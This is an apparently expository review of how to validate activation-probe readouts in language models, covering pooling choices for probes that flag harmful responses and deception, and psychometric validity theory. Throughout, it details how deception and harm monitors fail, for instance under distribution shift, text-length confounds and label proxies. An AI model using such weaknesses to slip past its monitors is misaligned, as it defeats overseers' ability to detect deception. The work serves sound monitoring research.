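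Last-token readings are affected most because the last token's meaning changes. In a finished response it is the end of the text, and in an unfinished one it is whatever word the model has just written. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) measured the resulting instability in seven models that write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before they answer. Its probes used the prompt and the reasoning to predict whether the final response would be harmful. On a scale from 0 to 1, the last-token prediction moved by 0.26 on average from each token to the next.

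The pooled predictions were much steadier. A running mean becomes smoother but slower to react as the text grows, because the thousandth token contributes only a thousandth of the average. With max pooling, the classifier in this study receives the highest value so far of each of many learned features. These maximum values can't decrease, but the prediction can still fall because the classifier can count some features as evidence against harm.

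Chrabąszcz and colleagues paired each of the seven models with four kinds of training data. Across these 28 combinations, the average AUROC was 0.720 for the last token, 0.913 for the mean and 0.925 for the maximum. The last token scored lowest in all 28. The mean and maximum differed far less, and the maximum scored higher in 18 combinations.

### When the test differs from the training data

The last token's deficit depends heavily on the probe's training data. These are Chrabąszcz and colleagues' AUROCs for each kind of training data, averaged over the seven models.

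| Training data | Last token | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own prompts and reasoning, with labels for the response that followed | 0.855 | 0.954 | 0.960 |
| Labelled messages in the usual chat format | 0.787 | 0.924 | 0.940 |
| Labelled messages inside a question about harm | 0.705 | 0.931 | 0.921 |
| Labelled responses, without their prompts, inside such a question | 0.533 | 0.844 | 0.878 |

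When the training data matched the test, the last token scored about 10 points below the maximum. When the training data was responses alone, it scored 35 points below the maximum and barely above chance. The AUROC of 0.35 mentioned at the start of this section is from this last row, for Qwen3-32B, where the maximum reached 0.88.

A likely reason is that a last-token probe learns from a single position. If that position follows a question about harm in training but a chain of thought in testing, the probe is applied to a kind of activation that was absent from its training data. A pooled probe uses many tokens, most of which are ordinary text in both cases. The same reasoning explains why last-token probes did well for Hazenoot and colleagues, who ended their prompts the same way in training and testing.

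The ranking of pooling rules can change with the model that wrote the text, even when the probes and the network supplying the activations stay the same. Guan and colleagues also fed responses written by a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, through the 32-billion-parameter model and applied the same four probes to the activations. The AUROC of the mean-pooled probe fell from 0.982, the highest of the four, to 0.844, the lowest, while that of the probe using the maximum of rolling means fell only from 0.971 to 0.962. In the test that scored responses piece by piece, the mean-pooled probe caught 2.4% of the harmful ones and the rolling-mean probe caught 76.9%. Their false-alarm rates were 4% and 8%, a difference far too small to explain that gap.

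### Changed accuracy and changed conclusions

A probe's accuracy is how well its scores match the labels. Pooling can change accuracy without changing the conclusion, as when AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.97. The conclusion changes when two researchers who use the same network and texts but pool differently would disagree about whether a concept is present, or how much of it there is.

Pooling can change accuracy enough to change the conclusion. In the role-play test of Bajwa and Poesio, logistic regression on the last token had an AUROC of 0.554 (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 0.60). Someone who had tried only that probe could fairly report almost no sign of information about deception that carries over to new scenarios. With mean pooling, the AUROC was 0.706. Guan and colleagues tried to predict harmful responses from a model's reasoning before the response began. They obtained 0.432 with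 the last token and 0.696 with the maximum of rolling means, so the reasoning seems useless for prediction with the first method and moderately useful with the second.

Conflicting results from different pooling rules are fairly easy to settle when the question is whether a network encodes something. A clear success with one rule is stronger evidence than a failure with another, provided the researcher did not try dozens of rules and report only the best.

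Pooling can also change conclusions without changing accuracy. On one set of 500 environmental test sentences, the three Llama-3.1-8B probes of Hazenoot and colleagues were all 93.8% accurate. But on ten-sentence test paragraphs, the rank correlation (where 1 is a perfect match in order) between a paragraph's score and its number of environmental sentences was 0.90 for the mean-pooled probe and 0.70 for the last-token probe. An analyst ranking companies' reports by environmental content could get quite different lists from these two probes.

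In 11 of the 12 combinations of topic and model, the pooling rule that was most accurate on validation sentences was not the mean. In 10 of those 11, the mean tracked the number of relevant sentences better than that rule did. Choosing a pooling rule by its detection accuracy therefore usually meant choosing a worse measure of how many sentences were relevant. The paragraphs were artificial, and the probes were trained only on single sentences, so the gap might shrink with training on longer texts.

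Pooling can also change estimates of how common a behaviour is. Guan and colleagues set thresholds meant to flag 5% of safe responses. The mean-pooled probe flagged 19% of safe responses in the test set and the last-token probe 10%, partly because only 51 safe responses were available for setting the thresholds. Of the 829 test responses, 42% were harmful, but the published rates imply that the mean-pooled probe flagged 52% and the last-token probe 46%. Although the probes' AUROCs differ by only 0.01, counting flagged responses would give noticeably different estimates of how often the same model responds harmfully.

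Few experiments directly test whether changing the pooling rule changes a conclusion. The comparisons described here all test whether probes detect a concept, except the paragraph experiment by Hazenoot and colleagues, which tests the amount of a concept. Papers usually report one AUROC or error rate per rule, which doesn't show how often two rules disagree about the same text. If two probes are each wrong on 6% of texts, they might agree on every text or disagree on as many as 12%. The comparisons also don't check whether a claim about a model, such as that a new version recognises tests more often than the old one, would still hold under a different pooling rule.

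## What would make a probe score a valid measurement?

Psychologists cannot observe anxiety or intelligence directly, so they infer them from answers to tests. For about a century they have argued over what justifies this inference. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives similar scores, and valid, roughly, if the scores measure what people take them to measure. Reliability has a standard definition, but validity has several rival definitions that require different evidence.

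The claim "this model represents deception" illustrates the differences. Suppose the evidence for it is the deception probe that Bajwa and Poesio fitted to Llama-3.1-8B. They used identical statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or deceptive.

### Reliability and the true score

Classical test theory, the basic mathematical model of testing, splits a score into two parts:

X = T + E

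where X is the observed score, T the true score and E the error. The true score is the average that a person would get over endless repetitions of the same test, and the error is whatever remains on one occasion. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores:

reliability = variance of T / variance of X

If true scores in a group have a variance of 4 and errors have a variance of 1, the observed score X has a variance of 5 and a reliability of 0.8.

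People remember their answers, learn and get tired, so nobody can run those repetitions. Borsboom's dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* (2003), examines the thought experiments that theorists used instead. In one, someone repeatedly asks a Mr Brown whether he favours the United Nations, washing his brain after each answer. In another, someone makes many copies of a person and tests each copy once.

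Both are routine with a language model, since anyone with its weights can start a fresh conversation or run a second copy. But the same text and weights give the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences, so E is almost zero and the reliability is almost 1 whatever the probe measures. For a reliability figure to be informative, researchers have to decide what should vary between repetitions. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026), a proposal for profiling the dispositions of AI models, suggests varying the prompt wording, the random seed, the available tools and the time of testing. For the deception probe, researchers could also refit w on a fresh sample of statements. Each choice of what to vary defines a different T. Generalizability theory, a later extension of this measurement model, handles several such sources of variation at once.

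Borsboom argues that a true score is specific to one test because it is defined as the average over repetitions of that test. A mean-pooled probe and a max-pooled probe therefore have different true scores for the same text. More repetitions bring each observed average closer to its own true score without reducing the difference between the two true scores.

High reliability also doesn't rule out a consistent error. For example, the maximum tends to rise with text length, and because this effect recurs on every repetition, it becomes part of T. If length adds a variance of 5 to the true scores in the example above, reliability rises from 0.8 to 0.9, even though length is now the largest source of variance in the score.

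### Construct validity and a network of predictions

An employer can check whether a test with blocks predicts job performance by correlating test scores with job performance. Job performance is then the criterion, the outcome used to check the test. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) dealt with attributes that have no adequate criterion. They called such an attribute a construct, which researchers postulate and expect to show in test performance.

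An AUROC against held-out labels is criterion evidence, so it is only as good as the labels. Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychiatrist who rates a patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. That rating is not obviously better than the test it is meant to check. The labels in Bajwa and Poesio's training data record which instruction preceded a statement, not whether the model was deceiving anyone.

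Construct validation relies on many results together. In Cronbach and Meehl's main example, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further results suggest that it measures anxiety. It correlates 0.45 with acquaintances' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims, both of which should correlate with a measure of ambition.

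These expectations come from what Cronbach and Meehl call a nomological network, the system of laws that links constructs to one another and to observations. The network gives the construct its meaning, and validation consists of testing the network's predictions. A small network for deception might predict that the score

- is higher when a model asserts something it has elsewhere treated as false than when it makes an honest mistake
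- rises when misleading the user would help the model with its task
- stays low when the model accurately reports somebody else's lie
- does not depend on the length or topic of a text once the amount of deception is the same.

Measuring accuracy cannot replace testing predictions like the last two. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) shows this with a simple example. Let T now be the concept and N a nuisance, each either 0 or 1, and let the score be T + αN, with α between 0 and 1. Every example with the concept scores at least 1, and every example without it scores at most α. The AUROC is therefore perfect, even though the nuisance changes the score.

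Cronbach and Meehl warn that when a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, in the other measure or in the idea of the construct. In Bajwa and Poesio's role-play test, for example, the logistic regression probe with last-token pooling did little better than chance. The probe may have been poor, the labels may have been poor, or lying on instruction and lying in character may have little in common inside the model. Mean pooling did clearly better, so the readout statistic caused at least part of the failure.

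Cronbach and Meehl doubted that one number could usually express construct validity, but they showed how to set limits on it. If creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.40² = 16% of the creativity test's reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity. The same calculation applies to a deception score that correlates 0.40 with text length in a dataset where deceptive and honest replies are equally long.

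They also allowed that a measure can become more trustworthy than the criterion first used to check it. People first trusted mercury thermometers because the readings agreed with how hot things felt. Later they trusted thermometers more than touch, because the readings were more regular and a theory explained them. A probe could likewise become more trustworthy than the labels used to train it, but good agreement with those labels would not be enough to show this.

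### Interpretations, uses and arguments

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, treats validity as a judgement about how well evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores and the actions based on it. On this view, we can judge whether a deception probe is valid only for a given interpretation and use of its scores. A company might use the probe to choose conversations for human review, to report that a new model deceives less than the old one, or to train the model. Good evidence for the first use could be inadequate for the others. Messick applies these principles to scores for objects and institutions as well as people, so extending them to neural networks is a small step.

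Messick describes two main threats to a score's validity, and a single probe can have both. Construct underrepresentation means that the measurement is too narrow. For example, a probe trained only on instructed lies may miss a model that misleads by leaving things out. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than the construct consistently affects the scores. One form of this is method variance, such as the effect of text length on a maximum score.

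Messick also counts the consequences of using a test as evidence about its validity, but distinguishes harm caused by a flawed measurement from harm that follows from an accurate one. If a deception monitor keeps interrupting novelists because it reacts to fictional liars, the harm comes from a flaw in the measurement. If it correctly detects that a popular model deceives its users and the company loses money, that loss doesn't count against the monitor's validity.

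To make such broad judgements easier to organise, Michael Kane, another measurement theorist, proposed writing out the interpretation as an argument that includes every inference from the test performance to the final use, and every assumption behind those inferences. Validation then means checking whether the argument is complete and its assumptions are plausible. For the deception probe, the argument might look like this.

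| Inference | Assumption | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| From activations to a score | The readout statistic suits the place where evidence of deception appears | Another reasonable pooling rule reverses the result |
| From these texts to similar ones | Wording and the choice of training examples matter little | Scores change when the instruction is reworded |
| From the score to deception | The score follows deception and not something that accompanies it | Honest replies score high after an instruction to deceive |
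| From deception in a text to a state of the model | The score reflects how the model processes the text, beyond the words it contains | Scores stay the same when the model's knowledge of the facts changes |
| From the model's state to a decision | Errors are rare enough at the threshold in use | The probe misses most cases at an acceptable false-alarm rate |

Kane's approach requires more support for more ambitious claims. The claim that a text evokes deception needs only the first three rows of the table, while the claim that the model represents deception also needs the fourth. The table also shows that pooling is an assumption that needs evidence. The approach's weakness is that the person making the argument chooses what to include, so a table can look complete when a row is missing.

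### Does the attribute have to exist?

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They reject defining validity by networks of predictions or judgements about use, though these may help people find out whether a test is valid.

Borsboom's dissertation gives two arguments against defining validity by correlations. First, measurements of the loudness of thunder and the intensity of lightning would probably correlate perfectly, since both depend on the strength and distance of the discharge, but they measure different attributes. Second, psychology's networks are too loose to identify a single attribute. For example, many things besides intelligence correlate positively with general knowledge and negatively with crime. The network for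 deception above has the same problem, because a general signal of conflict between a model's words and its stored knowledge would satisfy most of the predictions.

Under this account, the deception claim requires a state of the network that can properly be called "deception", and a causal path from that state through the activations to the score. Steering, in which researchers push activations along w and watch the output, instead tests the path from the activations to the model's behaviour. A model might compute a signal of its own deception that no later layer uses. A probe that reads this signal could be valid even though steering along it might have no effect. Steering might also make a model lie even though the score on ordinary texts mostly follows the topic rather than deception.

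A more direct test would change the supposed cause of the score by editing one fact in a copy of a model, so that the same sentence agrees with what the original has learned but contradicts what the copy has. If the probe detects deception and both models are given a reason to mislead, the sentence should score higher in the copy. This test would isolate only one ingredient of deception, and the edit might shift the score for unrelated reasons. But it follows the advice of Borsboom and colleagues to study the processes by which an attribute affects the score.

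Their account has a practical drawback. Borsboom's dissertation makes validity all-or-nothing and leaves how well a test measures to other parts of the theory. A score with 1% of its variance from deception and 99% from text length would count as a valid measure of deception. Anyone deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how large the other influences are. Cronbach and Meehl's limits and Messick's two threats are more useful for this.

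### Measurement theory in machine learning

Jacobs and Wallach (2021) brought construct validity into the debate about algorithmic fairness. They traced many harms to a mismatch between a construct, such as a defendant's risk of reoffending, and the quantity used as a proxy for it. Researchers have since applied the idea to tests of language models. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, studied tests of whether a program can tell which words refer to the same person or thing. The tests used competing definitions of the task and ranked programs differently. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that benchmark results need the formal models of measurement theory, and *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) returns to the 1955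 account.

These works concern what models do. Treating a trained model or probe as the measuring instrument raises a further problem, because training fixes what the instrument measures only indirectly. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, imagines two thermometers that learned from data how to turn sensor signals into temperatures. Both pass the usual accuracy tests, but they disagree by an amount that depends on the temperature. An engineer would conclude that at least one of them is not measuring temperature properly. Žliobaitė calls the missing property measurement stability:

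m₁(o, c) ≈ m₂(o, c)

Here m₁ and m₂ are any two instruments that the same training procedure could have produced, o is any observation, and c is any context in which the quantity stays the same. The sign ≈ allows for harmless changes of scale, such as Celsius to Fahrenheit. Robustness, by contrast, is about whether one trained model's output holds up when the input changes.

Hazenoot and colleagues built probes for environmental content that are equally accurate but rank the same paragraphs differently. These probes fail this test if one regards the pooling rule as an arbitrary detail. Stability does not guarantee validity, however. If every deceptive example in the training data contains the word "deceptive", all the resulting probes may agree because they all detect the word.

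*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) puts measurement first in a sequence of principles for explaining networks, and treats measurement choices as part of the evidence for an interpretation. It uses human vision to illustrate the gap between encoding information and using it. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Showing that a network uses a direction would still leave open what the direction does. If pushing a model's activations along a direction makes the model lie, that direction might represent deception or a broader tendency to follow bad instructions.

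Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for grading claims about the internals of networks, provides the strictest assessment. Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* covers whether the concept is coherent, whether the instrument is trustworthy, whether interventions support the claim, whether the result generalises and whether the wording fits the evidence. The grades run from "Proposed" to "Validated", and no published paper has reached "Validated". The framework's *Case Study* of probing grades standard probes as "Proposed". It lists seven predictions that should hold if a model represents a concept, of which a successful probe confirms only one, that the concept is decodable. A successful intervention along the probe's direction can raise the grade to "Causally suggestive". "Mechanistically supported", the grade below "Validated", also requires control tasks (checks of how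 well a probe does on arbitrary labels) and agreement between different methods.

This verdict is fair for the claim that a model represents deception in a way that affects its behaviour. It is too strict for more modest claims, since an operator who only wants to flag deceptive texts doesn't need to know whether the model uses the direction. The case study also describes a probe's failure as informative but its success as ambiguous. That is hard to reconcile with its warning that linear probes can miss non-linear representations, as happened with Saurez and colleagues' small transformer.

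### Where networks differ from people

Networks are better subjects than people in some ways. Researchers can record every activation, repeat a test without earlier runs affecting the result, and change one part of a copy while leaving the original intact. Cronbach and Meehl cite a study of brain surgery patients as evidence about what a maze test measures. Similar interventions on networks are easy to make and reverse.

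The effects of removing part of a network can be hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues point out that when researchers remove attention heads (parts of a layer that move information between tokens), later components partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies with the input. A small effect may therefore mean that the removed head did little or that other components took over its work.

The small number of models is a more serious limitation. Test developers can recruit hundreds of people, whereas Chrabąszcz and colleagues compared seven models. Suppose a deception score correlates 0.5 with an independent measure of deceptive behaviour. With 100 people, the usual 95% confidence interval would be about 0.34 to 0.63. With seven models, it would be about −0.41 to 0.91, which is compatible with a strong positive relationship or none at all. Even this interval is optimistic, because the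 formula assumes independent cases and many models share ancestors or training data.

Scoring thousands of texts with one network shows how scores vary within that network, but not how networks differ. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that a model of differences between people does not by itself support causal claims about what happens within one person. Probe users usually reason in the opposite direction. After finding that a score separates deceptive from honest texts in one network, they use it to claim that one network is more deceptive than another, which needs separate evidence.

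The hardest problem is that "deception" is a category people developed to describe people. It combines a false or misleading message with knowledge of the truth and an intention to mislead. A network might have one state for the whole combination, separate states for its parts, or states for categories nobody has named. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give the simple case of a neuron in a translation model that responds to male doctors. If all the doctors in the data are men and all the men are doctors, the data can't show whether the neuron stands for "doctor" or "male". Telling them apart takes new examples, such as women who are doctors or men who aren't.

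If the network turned out to have no single state for deception, Cronbach and Meehl would let researchers revise or split the construct. On Borsboom's account, a probe could not then be a valid measure of deception, though it might validly measure something narrower, such as having received an instruction to lie. Bajwa and Poesio's training data support that narrower name more directly than they support "deception".

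## How can one test whether several readouts measure the same concept?

One test is to score the same texts with each readout and correlate the results. If deception scores from mean pooling and max pooling rise and fall together, both may be measuring deception, or both may be responding to the topic, the length of the text or a flaw in the probe's training data. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed distinguishing such explanations by measuring at least two concepts, each by at least two methods, and examining all the correlations together.

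### The matrix and its criteria

Campbell and Fiske call any test a "trait-method unit" because its scores reflect both the trait and the procedure for measuring it. A probe score likewise reflects both the concept and the readout, and one can't tell from a single score how much each contributes.

Suppose a researcher runs a deception probe and a sycophancy probe on the same texts and pools each probe's token scores both by mean and by maximum. The correlations between the four resulting sets of scores, invented for this example, are as follows.

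| | Deception, mean | Sycophancy, mean | Deception, maximum | Sycophancy, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, mean | (reliability) | | | |
| Sycophancy, mean | 0.70 | (reliability) | | |
| Deception, maximum | 0.45 | 0.35 | (reliability) | |
| Sycophancy, maximum | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.70 | (reliability) |

The diagonal holds each score's reliability, for example across refits of the probe on fresh training samples. The other entries form three groups:

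- Same concept, different readouts: 0.45. Campbell and Fiske call these entries the validity diagonal.
- Different concepts, same readout: 0.70. These are the heterotrait-monomethod correlations.
- Different concepts, different readouts: 0.35. These are the heterotrait-heteromethod correlations.

Campbell and Fiske set four criteria. Meeting the first criterion in this table is convergent evidence, and meeting the other three is discriminant evidence.

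| Criterion | In the example | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for the same concept correlate substantially across readouts | 0.45 | Yes |
| They correlate more than scores that share neither concept nor readout | 0.45 against 0.35 | Yes, narrowly |
| They correlate more than scores for different concepts under one readout | 0.45 against 0.70 | No |
| The concepts relate to one another in the same pattern whichever readouts are compared | Needs at least three concepts | Unknown |

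In the example, a text's mean-pooled deception score predicts its mean-pooled sycophancy score better than it predicts its max-pooled deception score, so the readout explains more of the agreement than the concept does. The correlation of 0.45 between the two deception scores would look respectable on its own. In ratings of trainee clinical psychologists that Campbell and Fiske considered typical of the best personality ratings of their time, self-ratings and teammates' ratings correlated between 0.31 and 0.46 for the best traits.

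Campbell and Fiske found this pattern in most of the data they collected. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. A likely cause is the halo effect, in which a child who makes a good impression gets good ratings on everything. Text length could similarly raise the correlations between max-pooled probes for different concepts, since a longer text tends to have a higher maximum for every concept.

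Scores for two concepts can also correlate highly because the concepts occur together in the texts. Someone who praises a business plan they know to be hopeless is being both deceptive and sycophantic, so the two scores should correlate in a collection full of such texts. Campbell and Fiske therefore advise including traits that ought to be independent. If deception also correlated 0.70 with a score for whether a text is about cooking, the readout would be the more likely cause. A collection with hardly any deception would lower every correlation that involves deception. Another approach is to edit a text so that only the other concept changes, as *Decodability Is Not Validity* does.

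### The heterotrait-monotrait ratio

Henseler, Ringle and Sarstedt (2015), in *A new criterion for assessing discriminant validity in variance-based structural equation modeling*, reduce the comparison to one number. The heterotrait-monotrait ratio divides the average correlation between measures of different concepts by the average correlation between measures of the same concept. In the example, the four correlations between a deception score and a sycophancy score are 0.70, 0.70, 0.35 and 0.35, so

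ratio = 0.525 / 0.45 = 1.17

The usual limit is 0.85. A ratio above 1 means that measures of different concepts agree more, on average, than measures of the same concept. Without the pairs that share a readout, the ratio would be 0.35 / 0.45 = 0.78, and the probes would pass.

The ratio also assumes that every measure reflects its concept equally strongly. Roemer, Schuberth and Henseler (2021) consider this unlikely in most studies, so *HTMT2* replaces the ordinary averages with geometric means. That lowers the example's ratio to 1.10, which is still well over the limit.

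### Two pooling rules are not independent methods

Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on one continuum, where agreement between two methods shows reliability if the methods are very similar and validity if they are very different. Two ways of pooling scores from the same probe are close to the reliability end, because they share the network, the activations, the direction w, the training examples and the labels. If the labels record whether the network was told to lie rather than whether it deceived, both pooled scores will have that error, and it can't be detected from their agreement.

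Part of the agreement is pure arithmetic, because the highest token score is also one of the numbers in the mean. If token scores are independent draws from a normal distribution, the correlation between a text's mean and its maximum is

r = 1 / (√n × standard deviation of the maximum)

where n is the number of tokens. This gives 0.54 for texts of 10 tokens, 0.23 for 100 and 0.09 for 1,000. On very short texts, then, mean and maximum can agree better than the 0.45 in the example even if the token scores are random noise.

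*PoolBench (2026)*, a benchmark of pooling rules, holds constant the training texts, the method of building directions and the choice of layer. This is the right design for finding out how pooling affects accuracy. But because the pooling rules share all three, agreement between them would be weak evidence that any of them measures the intended concept.

A shared source of error raises all the correlations between methods, including those on the validity diagonal. Campbell and Fiske suggest that in practice one can hope only for evidence of "relative validity", meaning agreement about a concept beyond what the methods share. In the example, this extra agreement is 0.45 − 0.35 = 0.10.

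Researchers can make their methods more independent by changing more than the pooling rule. This table lists pairs of methods, roughly from least to most independent.

| What differs | What the methods still share | What agreement helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling rule | Network, activations, direction, training examples, labels | An effect of one way of combining tokens |
| Probe type, such as difference of means or logistic regression | Network, activations, training examples, labels | A quirk of one fitting method |
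| Training set, such as instructed lies or role-play | Network, and often the labelling procedure | A peculiarity of one dataset |
| Probe or sparse autoencoder feature | Network and activations | An error in the probe's labels |
| Probe or behaviour | Network, and often the text | A mistake in reading the activations |

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without concept labels, to express each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A researcher must still decide which feature represents deception. If they choose the one that best separates the probe's training examples, the autoencoder feature and the probe both depend on the same labels, so they are less independent than two probes with separately labelled training sets.

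Behaviour is the most independent source of evidence, but how independent it is depends on how researchers score it. A language model that judges whether a reply is deceptive reads the same words that produced the activations, so the judge and the probe could both be reacting to vocabulary. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models (2026)* uses human ratings of behaviour as its main criterion because model judges may share biases with the models they rate. Its multitrait-multimethod matrix is less independent, since it compares the models' answers to one questionnaire with their scores on another. A better check for deception would use information from outside the text. Researchers could ask the model the same factual question in a separate conversation where it has no reason to mislead, and see whether the answers conflict.

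Independence also makes disagreement between methods harder to interpret. Campbell and Fiske list three explanations: neither method measures the trait, only one does, or the trait is not a single thing. A fourth is possible when one of the methods measures behaviour, since a network might represent deception without acting on it.

Low correlations between different concepts also mean little if the validity diagonal (the correlations between readouts of the same concept) is low. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas (2026)* compared two programs that score text for psychological traits. The two programs' scores for the same trait correlated only 0.06 on average, and their scores for different traits were about as weakly correlated. Two sets of random numbers would give the same result, so the low correlations between traits are weak support for the paper's interpretation that neither program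 systematically confuses them.

### Separating concept from readout with factor models

Since the 1970s, researchers have used factor models to estimate how much of each score comes from the trait and how much from the method. For concept i and readout j, the model is

x(i,j) = λT(i) + γM(j) + e(i,j)

where x is the score, T is the text's level of the concept, M is its tendency to score high under that readout whatever the concept, and e is everything else. The loadings λ and γ say how strongly T and M affect the score, and can differ from score to score. The concept factors may correlate with one another, and so may the readout factors, but the model assumes that concepts don't correlate with readouts. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, describe this version, the correlated-trait–correlated-method model, as a conceptual gold standard but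 not an empirical one.

The invented example shows why. Suppose the loadings are the same for all four scores, and let a be the share of variance due to the concept, b the share due to the readout, φ the correlation between the two concepts and ψ the correlation between the two readouts. The three values in the matrix then give three equations:

a + ψb = 0.45

φa + b = 0.70

φa + ψb = 0.35

Subtracting the last equation from each of the others gives a(1 − φ) = 0.10 and b(1 − ψ) = 0.35. So 10% of the variance is specific to one concept and 35% is specific to one readout. Another 35% is common to all four scores, and we can't tell from the matrix whether it comes from overlap between the concepts or between the readouts.

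| Assumption | Share due to concept | Share due to readout | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readouts are unrelated (ψ = 0) | 45% | 35% | 0.78 between concepts |
| Concepts are unrelated (φ = 0) | 10% | 70% | 0.50 between readouts |

Both solutions, and all the solutions between them, reproduce every correlation exactly because there are four unknowns and only three equations. Adding concepts and readouts would not help if they only repeated the same three correlations.

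Campbell and Fiske discuss a real case with the same ambiguity, a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used both verbal and pictorial questions. By one estimate, 61% of the systematic variance was common to all four scores, 21.5% was specific to the question format and 11.5% to the subject matter. The shared variance could reflect general experience of industrial work or skill at multiple-choice tests.

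When very different solutions fit almost equally well, the fitting program may fail to converge or may return an impossible solution, such as one with a negative variance. Marsh and colleagues report that both happen often, even with data simulated from the model. Researchers have therefore tried simpler versions, which assume that the method factors are uncorrelated, leave one of them out, or replace them with correlations among the leftover terms e. These versions are more stable, but the simplification can determine the result. For the mean and maximum, assuming that their method factors are uncorrelated would attribute everything the two readouts share to the concept, including any shared response to topic or vocabulary.

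Experts don't agree on which model is best. Marsh and colleagues return to Campbell and Fiske's comparisons but first correct the correlations for measurement error, using several indicators for each combination of trait and method. They then test whether the differences between groups of correlations are larger than chance would produce. For probes, the indicators could be copies of a probe fitted to separate samples of training texts. This would remove noise from the choice of training texts, but not an error that all the samples share.

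### Where researchers have used the matrix

*Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) is an early application of the matrix to the internals of language models. Li and colleagues used the matrix to test measures of how good a concept explanation is. Some of these measures assess faithfulness, which is how much the model's output changes when researchers alter an activation along the concept's direction. Others assess readability, which is how well the words that most activate the concept fit together. Li and colleagues computed the measures for 200 concepts from a small language model, Pythia-70M.

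They first required a reliability of 0.9, and four measures failed:

- LLM-Score, in which a language model describes a concept and then predicts activations from its own description, gave results that changed too much on repetition.
- GRAD-Loss, the change in the model's training loss after a tiny push along the concept's direction, varied too much between subsets of the data.
- IN-UCI and IN-UMass, which are based on how often words occur together, also varied too much between subsets.

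The remaining faithfulness measures had an average rank correlation of about 0.5 with one another, but their correlations with readability measures ranged from 0.0 to 0.3. This is the pattern Campbell and Fiske looked for. However, faithfulness measures agreed more when they used the same method to alter the activation or to measure the change in output, so method variance was present here too. Readability also covered more than one thing, since its measures for words in the input and for words the model goes on to produce correlated below 0.15.

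Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied the same reasoning to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They correlated the benchmarks' rankings of the models, after excluding eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems. Existing benchmarks don't measure every concept with every method, so the full matrix couldn't be filled in, but parts of it were nearly complete. Among social bias benchmarks, rankings agreed more between the race and gender versions of the same benchmark than between different benchmarks of gender bias. This is the same failure as in the invented example, where 0.70 exceeds 0.45.

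Desai and colleagues estimated how well a shared concept and a shared scoring format each predicted agreement between benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. The coefficient was 0.138 for a shared concept and 0.275 for a shared format. When they distinguished only between benchmarks scored by a language-model judge and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared.

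They also found that BBQ may be mislabeled as a bias benchmark. BBQ presents ambiguous situations, such as two people going to the gym together, and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer incorrectly because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks. However, the study did not remove the effect of general ability, which could make benchmarks of different concepts agree.

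### Has anyone built the matrix for probe readouts?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have built a full multitrait-multimethod matrix for probe readouts. *Mechanistic Validity* proposes a related matrix for circuits, the groups of components that carry out a particular task in a network, in which the methods are different ways of finding circuits. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for model-generated text, in which the methods are changes to the prompt.

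In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) ran the closest experiment to a multitrait-multimethod study, though they did not present it as one. They built probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models and applied them to 100 ten-turn conversations per model. They read each probe both as a mean over the model's reply and at single tokens. They also asked the models to rate the same states from 0 to 9.

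Two checks that did not involve the ratings supported the probes. In one, Martorell and Bianchi steered each model in both directions along a probe. For every model and concept, a separate language model picked the response steered towards the named state, such as happiness, more often than chance. In the other, they instructed the models to write replies expressing one extreme or the other, and removed the instruction before scoring the replies. Replies written to express the named state scored higher in all 32 combinations of model and concept, and the difference was significant in 31. Both results are convergent evidence, but neither check tests whether a probe responds more to its own concept than to the other three.

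The models' self-ratings did badly on a test of that kind. Even at the token where the model begins its answer to the rating question, the rating was most strongly associated with its own concept's probe in only 9 of the 32 cases. In Llama-3.1-8B, the wellbeing rating's association was 0.77 with the interest probe and 0.10 with the wellbeing probe. Ratings of different concepts also correlated with each other at 0.23 on average, while the average correlation between the corresponding probe scores was near or below zero. This suggests that the act of rating adds something common to all four ratings.

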